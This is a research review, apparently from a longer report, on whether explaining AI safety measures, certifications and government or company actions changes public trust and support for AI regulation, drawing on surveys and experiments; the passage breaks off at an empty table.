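This is good evidence that information can change opinions about AI for at least several days. It is weaker evidence that explanations do so, because the researchers did not compare comments that gave a mechanism with comments that only made a claim. Some comments did give a mechanism, including one on discrimination that explained how a system with no data on race can still use facts associated with race, such as living in a poor neighbourhood. Another said that AI might judge more consistently than people, because emotion or tiredness can influence human decisions.

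King's College London calls the information "objective", but it consisted of experts' opinions and predictions, and the researchers chose seven of the eight comments to lean the same way. People who are open to learning from a fair account can also be misled by a selective one.

### Mechanisms in other fields

Research on global warming comes closer to testing the effects of explanation. Ranney and Clark, in *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, asked 270 San Diego park visitors and community college students how global warming works. Only 12% mentioned gases trapping heat, and nobody correctly mentioned the absorption of light. Yet the basic mechanism can be explained in a few sentences. Sunlight warms the Earth, which gives off the energy as infrared light. Greenhouse gases absorb that light and slow its escape, so adding more of them warms the planet.

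Yet 80% accepted that global warming was happening. Those who knew more about the mechanism were somewhat more likely to accept it (r = 0.22), but most people had reached their view without knowing the mechanism. This fits the earlier finding that people can support an AI "off switch" without knowing what one would be.

Ranney, Clark and colleagues then tested whether teaching the mechanism changes minds. In *Improving Americans’ Modest Global Warming Knowledge* (2012), they gave 149 people a 400-word explanation, which produced large gains in knowledge and greater acceptance of climate change. In four experiments, lessons of two to 45 minutes had lasting effects on understanding. Acceptance rose among conservatives as well as liberals.

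Ranney and Clark think explaining a mechanism is an especially good way to settle disputes. When two sides quote rival authorities, a listener may have no way to choose between them. Once the listener knows the mechanism, a doubter has to say which step is wrong or why the effect is too small to matter. An explanation of an AI safety measure could similarly help a critic point to the step most likely to fail.

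In their other experiments, seven relevant statistics also increased acceptance of global warming, even though they didn't explain how it works. Misleading statistics reduced acceptance and greatly reduced people's confidence in their own knowledge. So explaining a mechanism works, but well-chosen facts may work too, and the studies give no clear reason to think a government must explain a mechanism to be believed.

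Another line of research seemed to show that thinking about how something works makes people more moderate. In *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (2013), Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues asked people to explain in detail how policies would work. Many found they understood less than they had thought, and their positions became less extreme. Listing reasons for their views did not have this effect.

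Later experiments have not supported the claim about moderation. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio tried to repeat the original experiments with groups of 306, 405 and 343 people. People again rated their understanding lower after trying to explain a policy, but their positions were no more moderate. An entry of the same title in FORRT's catalogue of replications also lists a 2023 study by Walker and colleagues, which found that people took more extreme positions when they set out their understanding.

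These failures are weak evidence about whether governments should explain safety measures, because participants had to produce explanations rather than read them. The finding that people overestimate how well they understand policies did hold up, so a researcher who wants to know whether an explanation worked should test people on it. In FrameWorks' pilot survey, 21% of people said their understanding of AI had changed, but their answers may reflect a sense of understanding more than actual understanding.

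### Explaining the problem is easier than explaining the remedy

Nearly all of this research explains a technology or a problem. Explaining a safety measure is different because readers need to see whether the measure would work. FrameWorks' example about policing explains only a problem. Police forces have long patrolled some Black neighbourhoods more heavily, so they have made more arrests there. An AI system trained on arrest records then predicts more crime in those neighbourhoods, and the police send more patrols. A reader who follows these steps can see that something should change, but not whether any particular measure would change it.

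Suppose a city responds with an audit. An explanation might say that auditors compare the system's predictions with a survey in which residents report the crimes they have suffered. If the system predicts far more crime in some neighbourhoods than residents report, the city stops using it until engineers correct the data. The reader can see how the audit could reduce the harm, and how it could fail if residents don't answer the survey or the city tolerates too large a gap between predictions and reports.

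People who understand the problem but not how audits work may support a weak audit as readily as a strong one, since both appear to address something they now care about. Evidence that explaining bias makes people more worried about it therefore would not show that explaining audits makes people better judges of them, even if the effect were large. McCall and colleagues are among the few researchers to have explained a protection itself, but they studied data privacy.

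## Whether technical detail makes people feel safer

If explaining a safety measure reassures people, those who learn how it works should feel safer than those who only hear that it exists. Supporters of action messages would expect little difference, because most people cannot check the detail. The closest test is by McCall and colleagues, who explained trusted execution environments to people and asked how safe they felt. However, the study concerns data privacy, and only two of its four scenarios involved AI.

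### Explaining a secure enclave

A trusted execution environment, also called a secure enclave, should protect a program and its data even if malicious software has taken over the operating system. It doesn't stop people who have permission to see the data from misusing it, so a medical researcher with access could still copy and sell a patient's records.

Participants imagined joining a medical study and buying a smart-home device, and all of them read that an enclave would protect their personal data. In the first survey, 469 people also read one of 12 explanations, each two or three sentences long. Some read a technical version, in which the enclave isolates a program "to protect the confidentiality and integrity of the program and data". Others read a non-technical version, in which the enclave isolates a program "to allow only authorized people to view or change the program and data".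 Half of the explanations also described protection against a specific threat, "even when other software on the computer is behaving maliciously".

People learned the most from non-technical wording and from explanations that named a threat, but the gains were narrow. In three of the four scenarios, people who had read about malicious software were more likely to answer the question about it correctly. Those who had read the non-technical wording did better on the question about who could see the data, although the difference was statistically significant in only one scenario. In both cases the explanation more or less contained the answer. People found it harder to work out what they had not read. While 87% knew that the research or development team could see their data, only 57% realised that somebody on that team could steal it.

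Understanding the explanation better did not make people feel much safer. Depending on the scenario, 24% to 28% of people thought their data would be completely safe, and 62% to 67% thought it would be somewhat safe. The choice of explanation made a significant difference to how safe people felt only for a smart light bulb, where they felt safer after reading the non-technical wording. It made no significant difference to whether people would join the study or buy the device.

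The second survey, of 497 people, tested whether an explanation is better than none, which the first survey could not do because everyone in it read one. Some participants received no explanation, and some could read a page of frequently asked questions with more technical detail, such as how a computer can check that an enclave is working properly. Of the people who received neither, 52% said the use of an enclave made them feel that their data was safe, compared with 80% of those who received an explanation, the extra page or both. The group with neither probably had only about 40 people, but the gap was statistically significant in all four scenarios.

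Explaining a protection can make people feel a good deal safer about it. Just naming it may also reassure them. Half of the people who got no explanation still said the enclave made them feel safe, even though 93% of survey participants had been unfamiliar with the technology.

But explaining the enclave did not reassure people about other aspects of the data collection. Among people who had read about how the enclave works, 51% felt safe about the team handling their data, compared with 54% of those who had not. The information also made no significant difference to how people felt about the organisation collecting the data, the purpose or the kind of data. Nor did it make them significantly more willing to take part or buy.

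The extra technical detail may have done some harm. McCall and colleagues give 40 estimates of how the question-and-answer page affected people's answers about the enclave's limits. People given the page did worse in 32 of them. Only two of the 40 estimates were statistically significant, and the same people answered several questions, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern is real, the page left people more confident in the enclave but less aware of what it cannot do.

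### What people still worried about

Participants' comments help explain why learning about the enclave changed so little else. In the first survey, 74 people raised possible risks. Hackers were the most common worry (27 people), followed by misconduct by people with legitimate access (23). Another 51 people wanted to know how anyone could be sure the enclave would work.

The second survey asked what else made people feel that their data would be safe or unsafe. The most common reasons for feeling unsafe were:

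- past data breaches (42 responses)
- the possibility that the organisation would use the data again in future (28)
- a belief that some of the data was unnecessary (24)
- the use of AI (19)
- possible bugs in the enclave's code (14)
- possible sale of the data (12)

Many of these worries are reasonable, because an enclave cannot stop a company from collecting more data than it needs or an authorised employee from selling what they see. A few people also disliked the technology's name. One did not believe that their information would be secure, "especially with the words 'trusted environment'".

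An earlier study by Musale and Lee seems to conflict with McCall and colleagues' results. McCall and colleagues describe it as finding that enclaves could make people more comfortable with smart-home devices collecting their data, especially people who understood what an enclave was. But Musale and Lee asked about particular conditions for sharing data, whereas McCall and colleagues asked about safety and willingness in general. People who understood enclaves may also have been more comfortable for other reasons.

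### A mathematical proof that hardly changed trust

If technical assurances make people feel safer, a mathematical proof should be the most effective kind. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. A proof could show, for example, that an AI investment adviser never recommends a risky portfolio to a cautious client.

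In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could invest any part of it through an online bank. (The abstract gives the sum as €10,000, but this must be a slip, since people invested about €55,000 on average.) One group had a human adviser. The other three had the same AI adviser, but one was told nothing about its quality, one was told that the testing organisation TÜV had certified it, and one was told that it had been mathematically proved to work correctly.

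| Information about the AI adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Sense of knowing how it works (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Certificate | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Mathematical proof | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof raised trust. People who read about the proof felt they better understood how the adviser worked, but did not rate it as more dependable. The differences in investment could easily be due to chance, including the €15,000 gap between the medians.

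This is only a partial test of technical explanation, because participants were told that a proof existed but not how it worked. Tausch and colleagues acknowledge that few people know what formal verification is and that their materials didn't explain it at length. The texts also included warnings that may have cancelled out some of the benefit. For example, people with the certified adviser read that certification did not ensure correct results.

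The researchers then told half of the participants that the adviser had earned 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after the gain than after the loss, a very large effect. Yet the text also gave market conditions as a reason for the result, and a few years of returns are weak evidence of how well an adviser works. The effect shows that the trust questions could detect a change, so a faulty questionnaire probably does not explain why the proof and the certificate made so little difference.

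### Encryption, statistical noise and labels

Research on other protections is similarly mixed. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Distler and colleagues found that explaining encryption does not necessarily make people feel as secure as possible, according to a review by McCall and colleagues. Stransky and colleagues found signs that written notices about encryption made people feel more secure and worked better than icons. Akgul and colleagues improved people's understanding of encryption but concluded that their explanations had slightly oversold it.

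Differential privacy adds random noise to the results of an analysis so that they reveal little about any one person. Xiong and colleagues found that explanations of it helped, but that people struggled with the technical terms. Karegar and colleagues found that metaphors aided understanding but could also mislead people. As McCall and colleagues summarise them, both studies mostly concern understanding, so they provide little evidence on whether explanations make people feel safer.

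A certification label shows people that somebody has checked an AI system without giving them a difficult explanation. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that labels on AI systems generally did not affect trust, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. Participants wanted verification the most even though they understood the labels for it the least, which suggests that people can value a technical check without understanding it.

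*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, 2023) reports a more favourable result. In a survey of 302 people, chosen to match the census, labels increased trust in AI systems and willingness to use them. Interviews with another 12 people suggested that labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but that worries about the AI's performance were harder to address. Like the enclave, a label may therefore reassure people about one danger but not another.

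People may trust a label without trusting AI. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports interviews about AI labels in which one participant distinguished trusting AI in general from trusting a label about a model's performance.

### Explaining a decision is a different task

The best evidence that explanations raise trust comes from research on individual AI decisions. Some charts show which facts influenced an AI system's prediction, such as what raised or lowered a patient's predicted risk of death. Many people find these charts hard to read. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven such charts, with and without an AI-written explanation. The explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust in the prediction by 0.26 points. Both effects were highly significant, and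 trust rose at least slightly in all seven cases.

Participants in this study read real explanations, unlike those in the Singapore experiment on company transparency. But they rated their own understanding and were not tested on it. They were also an unusual group, since 59% said they used tools for explaining AI at least once a week. At least one text also included the result that a chart for finding faulty circuit boards had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which is a good reason to trust the system even for someone who can't follow the chart.

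*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) found a much larger effect in a loan-approval game. Trust averaged 2.98 out of 5 with no explanation and 4.22 with explanations that people could question. But the study had only 15 participants across four conditions, so it adds almost nothing to the evidence.

Even if explaining decisions reliably raises trust, explaining safety measures may not. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to reject a woman's loan application and tells her that her debts are larger than her yearly income. She knows both figures, so she can check the reason, and she can respond by appealing or paying off a debt. If the bank instead explains how testers attacked the system before its release, she has nothing to check the explanation against, because she did not see the tests and cannot observe any harm they prevented.

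The two kinds of explanation also address different worries. An explanation of a decision covers what the person is being asked to trust, while an explanation of a safety measure usually covers only one of several dangers. Explaining a safety measure may also alert people to a danger they had not considered, as the precaution in the Austrian study of mobile-phone masts may have done.

Higher trust also doesn't mean that people have learned something true. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people right and wrong answers from an AI system, each with a plausible explanation. When people said they had based their trust on the explanation, they rated their trust in wrong answers at an average of 4.53 out of 7 and in right answers at 4.59, a difference that could be due to chance.

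### Why the effects might be weak

People's existing confidence that a system works does not seem to explain why technical detail adds little. Tausch and colleagues mention a related idea from research on website seals, that a label raises trust only when people start with little of it, but their own participants had plenty of room to become more trusting. Without any assurance, trust in the AI adviser averaged 3.16 out of 5, close to the middle of the scale, while mistrust averaged 3.97. In the enclave surveys, too, most people did not think their data would be completely safe.

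In a weaker and more plausible version of this account, hearing that a protection exists provides much of the reassurance, so an explanation has less to add. That would fit the 52% of people who felt safe because of an enclave that nobody had explained to them, and it would also favour action messages. But McCall and colleagues told everyone about the enclave, so nobody knows how safe people would have felt if they hadn't heard about it.

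Alternatively, the studies may have been too small to detect real effects, although this is unlikely to explain the results on trust in the investment adviser. With about 130 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the proof's effect on trust runs from roughly −0.37 to +0.11 standard deviations, so a large benefit is improbable. The experiment could have missed a worthwhile effect on behaviour, because the interval for the average amount invested runs from about €3,000 less to about €12,000 more.

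Small samples better explain some of the results on enclaves. In their second survey, McCall and colleagues estimated how three explanations and two ways of offering the question-and-answer page affected people in each of four scenarios. None of the 20 estimates for felt safety was statistically significant, but 19 were positive. For willingness to take part or buy, 10 were positive and 10 negative. Because each person took part in two scenarios, the estimates overlap and are weaker evidence than 20 separate experiments. Even so, they suggest that explanations make people feel somewhat safer, and that this has little or no effect on what they are willing to do.

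The remaining account is that people are worried about something else, particularly the motives of whoever runs the system. This fits the enclave results well, since explanations made people feel safer about the enclave itself but not about the team that would handle their data. However, motives explain only some of the worry, because people who mentioned hackers, bugs and past breaches were worried about competence or outside attackers. It would be more accurate to say that technical detail reassures people about the danger a measure addresses, and that many of their worries are about other dangers.

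The investment study is consistent with this. News about money changed people's trust, and a proof that an adviser follows its clients' wishes does not show that it will make them money. To test the idea properly, researchers would need to ask people what worries them most, then randomly assign each person an explanation of a measure that addresses that worry or a measure that addresses a different one.

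If the idea is right, the effect of explaining an AI safety measure should depend heavily on the listener. An account of red teaming might reassure somebody who fears that a chatbot will help a terrorist build a weapon. But many people distrust AI companies, and the same account would do much less for somebody who expects the company to ignore the testers' findings.

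## Whether it matters who is acting

People who expect a company to ignore its own testers may feel differently about testing by a government or an independent body. A researcher could check this by showing people the same announcement of AI testing and changing only the name of the body that runs it. Researchers have mostly asked instead whom people trust and who should write the rules, so their results do not directly measure the effect of a message about action.

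One small experiment tested the effect of naming a proposal's backer, though the proposal concerned the ownership of AI companies, not their safety. In June 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 US adults about making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that the idea came from Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator. According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 69% supported the proposal without his name and 64% with it. Among Republicans, support fell from 59% to 48%. The overall drop could be due to chance, but it is plausible that his name put off some Republicans.

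### Wanting the government to act and doubting that it can

In a February and March 2026 survey of 1,330 adult American citizens, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) answered "too little." Even among people who expected AI's effects to be very positive, 43% agreed.

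Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that 67% of US adults had little or no confidence in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively". This is consistent with the Annenberg result, since people may want a government to do more because they think it is doing badly. But it means that many people who approve of an announcement in principle will doubt that anything will come of it.

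Those doubts depend heavily on who is in office.

| Share with little or no confidence | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans, in the government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% |
| Democrats, in the government to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 74% |
| Republicans, in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% |
| Democrats, in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 65% |

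The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys. The 20-point rise among Democrats probably reflects their view of the new administration more than their view of government in general. If so, telling people that "the government is acting" will reassure different people after each change of power, even if the same officials run the same tests.

By autumn, neither party had much of an advantage on AI. In AP-NORC's survey of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

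A few days later, Trump gave a real action message when he said that several large AI developers had voluntarily agreed to follow safety principles, including independent audits. The agreements set no penalty for breaking them. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters ended at about the same time, on October 5. In it, 57% of voters, including a third of Republicans, said the administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and 54% said so of Congress, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Most Democrats (80%) and Republicans (61%) supported stricter regulation. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* reports that in November only 26% of registered voters approved of his record on AI. The announcement plainly did not win over most voters. It may still have helped or hurt a little, but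 these polls can't show that because they asked different questions.

### Suspicion of companies

AI companies fare worse when pollsters ask about them directly. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% had a lot. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which nearly three in four respondents said technology firms weren't doing enough to prevent harm.

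Pew found that fewer people lacked confidence in companies (59%) than in the government (67%), which seems to point the other way. But Pew applied different standards, asking whether the government would be effective and whether companies would be responsible. It also asked about "U.S. companies", which could include any company that uses AI, such as a bank or supermarket. A broader review, GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, found low to moderate trust in technology companies to govern AI, and often not much trust in governments either.

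Verasight's June survey compared the two more directly. The table uses figures from Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026).

| Question | Most common view | Other views | Unsure or unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should companies have to publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems? | Support, 89% | Oppose, 11% | None recorded |
| Should those systems need independent review before deployment? | Support, 89% | Oppose, 11% | None recorded |
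| Who should have the final say when government and companies disagree on safety? | Government, 49% | Companies, 16% | 35% |
| Whom do the rules proposed by AI companies mainly serve? | The companies, 43% | Both equally, 15%; the public, 9% | 33% |
| In one dispute, who was better placed to judge whether a model was safe? | Government, 30% | Anthropic, 14% | 56% |

Respondents apparently couldn't answer "not sure" to the first two questions, so some of the 89% may have had no real opinion. On questions where people could say they didn't know, at least a third did.

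The last question was about a public quarrel between the government and Anthropic, an AI company, over the safety of a new model. Most people said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, even though the question began "If you had to pick". Among the 44% who chose a side, twice as many trusted the government as trusted Anthropic, which Verasight's headline presented as a finding about Americans in general. Republicans preferred the government by 38% to 9%. A statement from either side in such a dispute will probably be among the first things most people hear about it, and they will have to judge it by their general impressions of governments and companies.

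### The appeal of independence

Independent checks are popular even when they have a drawback. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. This is better evidence than Verasight's 89%, because Quinnipiac's question included the drawback.

British opinion looks similar. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89% of respondents to a late 2025 UK poll supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. The poll was run by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI. The institute has its own position on the issue. Writing on its behalf in *Great (public) expectations*, Parker (2025) argues that making AI "safe before sale" is essential to public confidence. It is also easy for people to support a regulator when no cost is named.

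An earlier survey gives more direct evidence about how safe people feel. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72% of 3,513 UK residents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. Respondents were predicting their own feelings, which people often do badly. In the same survey, according to Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*, over 75% wanted "government or independent regulators", rather than private companies alone, to oversee AI safety. Because that wording groups government with independent regulators, the result doesn't show which of them people prefer.

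Independent review may also reassure people less than they expect. An outside certificate did not raise trust in an AI adviser in a study by Tausch and colleagues, and labels tested by Wischnewski and colleagues raised trust only among people who already trusted the issuer. People may strongly support independent review as a policy and still not trust a product more when they hear that a particular reviewer has approved it.

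### When the actor is one feature among several

In polls that mention only the actor, people have nothing else to respond to. Lundgren and Tallberg avoided this problem in their seven-country conjoint experiment of December 2025 by varying each rule's purpose and reach as well as the actor. Each participant compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare.

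People were only 2.9 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if the government wrote the rules, compared with 12.5 points if the purpose was safety. Both figures understate the preferences somewhat, because the two proposals in a pair often had the same author or purpose. The results imply that people picked the government's version about 52.5% of the time when the proposals differed on who wrote the rules, and the safety version about 61% of the time when they differed on purpose.

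The average also hides large differences between countries.

| Country | Advantage of safety over innovation (points) | Advantage of government over technology firms (points) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.3 (not significant) | 10.5 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 |
| India | 3.0 (not significant) | 1.6 (not significant) |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 |
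| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 (not significant) |

The preference for government disappeared in India and South Africa and reversed in Brazil. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private bodies where the state is less able to govern complex technology. China was the only country where the actor clearly mattered more than the purpose, although people there may be reluctant to rate their government poorly in a survey. Across all seven countries, government had an advantage of 4.6 points in policing and 3.4 points in warfare, but almost none in the workplace.

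Even the modest average preference for government may not be robust. Participants considered the three subjects in random order, and the preference was weaker for the first subject they saw. The researchers' estimates imply a gap of about half a point for the first subject and roughly three to five points for the later ones. People may have needed some practice before they noticed or cared who wrote the rules, so the preference may also be weak among ordinary listeners, who hear an announcement once.

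Verasight found a much larger gap, with 49% for government and 16% for companies. One likely reason is that people treat the actor as a clue to the purpose. When asked only who should decide, they may assume that a company will put its own interests first. Lundgren and Tallberg's participants didn't have to guess, because each proposal stated its aim. If they had disbelieved companies that claimed to put safety first, a safety purpose should have helped government proposals much more than company ones, but the difference was 1.3 points and not statistically significant.

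However, the experiment presented the purpose of an imaginary rule as fact, whereas a real company has to persuade people that its stated purpose is sincere. The experiment also covered only who develops a rule, not who tests models or enforces the result, and it did not include an independent body. It therefore suggests that the actor matters little once people accept the aim, but not that a company can easily persuade them to accept it.

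### Trust in government and support for rules

If people support rules mainly because they trust the government, an action message should work best where that trust is high. The findings of two studies seem to conflict. Lundgren and Tallberg found that confidence in one's government did not predict agreement that AI "requires regulation". Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, concluded from a survey of 1,099 US adults in mid-2023 that people with more trust in government showed stronger support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems.

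The conclusion depends on a statistical adjustment. Without it, people who trusted governments more were less likely to want AI slowed down (r = −0.28) or advanced systems banned (r = −0.20). They also tended to trust AI companies and AI systems, and people with that trust see less need for restrictions. After adjusting for trust in companies and AI, Bullock and colleagues found that each additional standard deviation of trust in governments was associated with 0.23 standard deviations more support for a slowdown and 0.20 more for bans.

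Both results can be correct because they come from different comparisons. A minister facing an audience that trusts the government should expect the first pattern, because those listeners also tend to trust companies. The adjusted result comes from an unusual comparison between people who differ in their trust in government but in nothing else the researchers measured.

Adjustment can't fully explain the difference, since Lundgren and Tallberg also held trust in technology firms constant. How each study measured trust probably matters more. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about confidence in the national government in general, while Bullock and colleagues averaged one question on trust with two on whether governments have the power to regulate AI. When Bullock and colleagues used the trust question alone, the effects of 0.23 and 0.20 both fell to 0.09. Most of the association thus seems to come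 from believing that governments have the power to regulate AI, and the remaining effect is not far from Lundgren and Tallberg's null result.

Other differences between the studies may contribute. Wanting AI slowed or banned is a stronger position than agreeing that it needs regulation. One study covered seven countries and the other only the United States, where a new administration took office between the two. Neither study can establish cause and effect, and people who want rules may come to believe that rules would work because they want them.

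Trust in government seems to affect whom people want in charge. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people with more confidence in their government more strongly preferred government authority to company authority. So distrust of a government may reduce support for regulation less than it reduces support for letting that government write the rules. If belief in a government's power to regulate does increase support, an announcement would do better to state what the testers can demand and forbid than to ask for trust.

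### Whether companies have earned the suspicion

Public suspicion of company promises is miscalibrated only if the promises are good. The best record of such promises comes from 2023, when the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by AI companies, including red teaming, public reporting on safety and protection of model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals a copy of them can run the model. Fifteen companies signed that year, and Apple joined in July 2024.

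Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored the 16 companies on them, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

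A company scored zero on an item if Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so the scores don't mean that the companies broke half their promises. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and firms have good reason not to describe their defences against theft in detail. Some commitments hardly applied to the few signatories that mostly don't develop models, and Apple had only five months before the cut-off.

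The scores could also be too generous. Wang and colleagues relied on the companies' own documents and used no outside reporting, so a company could score well by describing a practice it carried out badly. The scores don't show whether making a promise changed what a company did.

The study shows that outsiders often couldn't tell whether companies had kept their commitments. The White House had created no way to monitor them. People who heard the announcement in 2023 were therefore right not to take it as proof of safety, and 89% support for compulsory disclosure looks like a sensible response to the same problem. Wang and colleagues recommend precise commitments backed by public evidence, such as a report six months later on what each company has done.

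Equal distrust of every company is harder to defend. The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, each scored at least 60%, while others had published almost nothing. Those differences at least partly reflect openness, but openness is a reason to give a company's claims more weight. Polls about "AI companies" can't show whether the public distinguishes between companies in this way. It seems unlikely that many people do, since 56% couldn't take a side in a prominent dispute about a single model.

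## Whether reassurance weakens demand for stronger rules

Nobody monitored the White House commitments of 2023, but they could still have had a political effect if people who heard about them saw less need for a law. The worry can be set out as a short argument:

1. People support rules on AI because they see a risk that nobody is dealing with.
2. A message that somebody is dealing with the risk makes it look smaller.
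3. The message therefore lowers support for further rules.

Researchers call it crowding out when support for one measure falls because people have heard that another is in place. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have tested the whole argument with a message about an AI safety measure. A few experiments on AI are relevant to parts of it. Research on environmental policy is closer in design to such a test, but its results conflict.

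### How closely support for rules follows perceived risk

The experiment by Brodeur and colleagues gives some evidence on the first step. Some of their 2,142 participants read that AI's electricity use could rival that of whole countries. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated AI's effect on the environment 29 points lower than a control group that read nothing. Their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies was 5 points higher (one-sided p = 0.027). So seeing a greater risk seems to increase support for rules, but support rose less than a fifth as much as the rating of AI's effect fell.

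People also want rules for reasons other than risk. In the Annenberg survey, many people who expected very positive effects from AI still thought the government had done too little. Some people may think powerful companies should answer to an outside body however small the risk, and news of a safety measure would give them no reason to change their minds.

If reassurance weakens support for rules by lowering perceived risk, its effect on support will be smaller than its effect on perceived risk. For example, if a message lowers perceived risk by 0.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of perceived risk changes support by 0.4 standard deviations, the message lowers support by 0.08 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 4,900 people in two equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. Several of the studies below were much smaller, so their failure to find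 a drop in support would not show that there was none.

### Telling people that safeguards exist

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, tested something close to a pure action message. They asked people to imagine working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience, meaning it could perceive and feel. One group read nothing more. Another read that there were no safeguards or norms to make negative or painful experiences less likely for the system, and a third read that there were safeguards. Everyone then rated how strongly they supported or opposed the project, from −2 to 2.

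| What members of the public read | Average support | Supported the project | Opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards were absent | −0.70 | 21% | 60% |
| Nothing about safeguards | 0.04 | 42% | 34% |
| Safeguards were present | 0.25 | 48% | 30% |

The gap between the first and last rows is large (0.95 points), mostly because learning that safeguards were absent lowered support by 0.74 compared with reading nothing. Learning that they were present raised it by only 0.21, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval about −0.03 to 0.45). People may already assume that a company has some safeguards, so hearing that they exist tells them little. Or the mention of pain may have alarmed people and offset part of the reassurance, much as the precaution did in the Austrian study of mobile-phone masts.

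The safeguards in this experiment protected the AI system, not the public, so the result applies to AI safety measures only by analogy. Participants learned only that the safeguards existed, so the experiment cannot show how people respond to an explanation of them. It also measured support for the project, not for rules. People who support a project because of its safeguards may well want a law to keep those safeguards in place. Elsewhere in the survey, 85% of the public agreed that developers should start putting safeguards in place now, and 66% wanted governments to regulate now, so at least half wanted both if those figures are right.

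### Good news about AI is not news about safety

The other half of the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues looks like direct evidence that reassurance reduces support for regulation. Some participants read that AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Compared with the control group, they rated AI's effect on the environment 21 points higher and were 4.2 points less supportive of stricter regulation.

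The abstract reports lower support for regulation, but the evidence for this is weak. The one-sided p-value was 0.069, above the usual 0.05 threshold even though a one-sided test is more lenient, and the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 1. The version that cited a news article had a clearer effect (a fall of 6.0 points, p = 0.034), but the researchers tested many combinations of message and outcome, which makes a low p-value more likely to turn up by chance.

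Even a solid result would not have settled the question, because the message described a benefit of AI rather than a safety measure such as reducing AI's own electricity use. Readers could have turned against regulation for fear of delaying the savings in buildings, while still thinking that data centres do just as much harm. News that data centres must now run on low-carbon power would instead give people a reason to think the harm is smaller, but no new reason to value AI. Brodeur and colleagues measured belief on one scale from negative to positive, which cannot show whether people saw less harm or more benefit. The FrameWorks finding that people grew calmer on hearing that AI is not conscious has a similar limitation.

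The good news raised support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling by 15 points, a much larger and clearer effect than it had on support for regulation. So it did not reduce support for government action in general, either.

### When companies act first

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) provides better evidence of crowding out. The researchers suspected that companies voluntarily adopt modest limits to prevent stricter laws. To test whether this could work, they asked American voters, environmental activists and government officials about proposed laws, with and without the assumption that companies had taken voluntary steps. The activists included 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group.

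| Proposed law | Modest voluntary step | More ambitious voluntary step |
|---|---|---|
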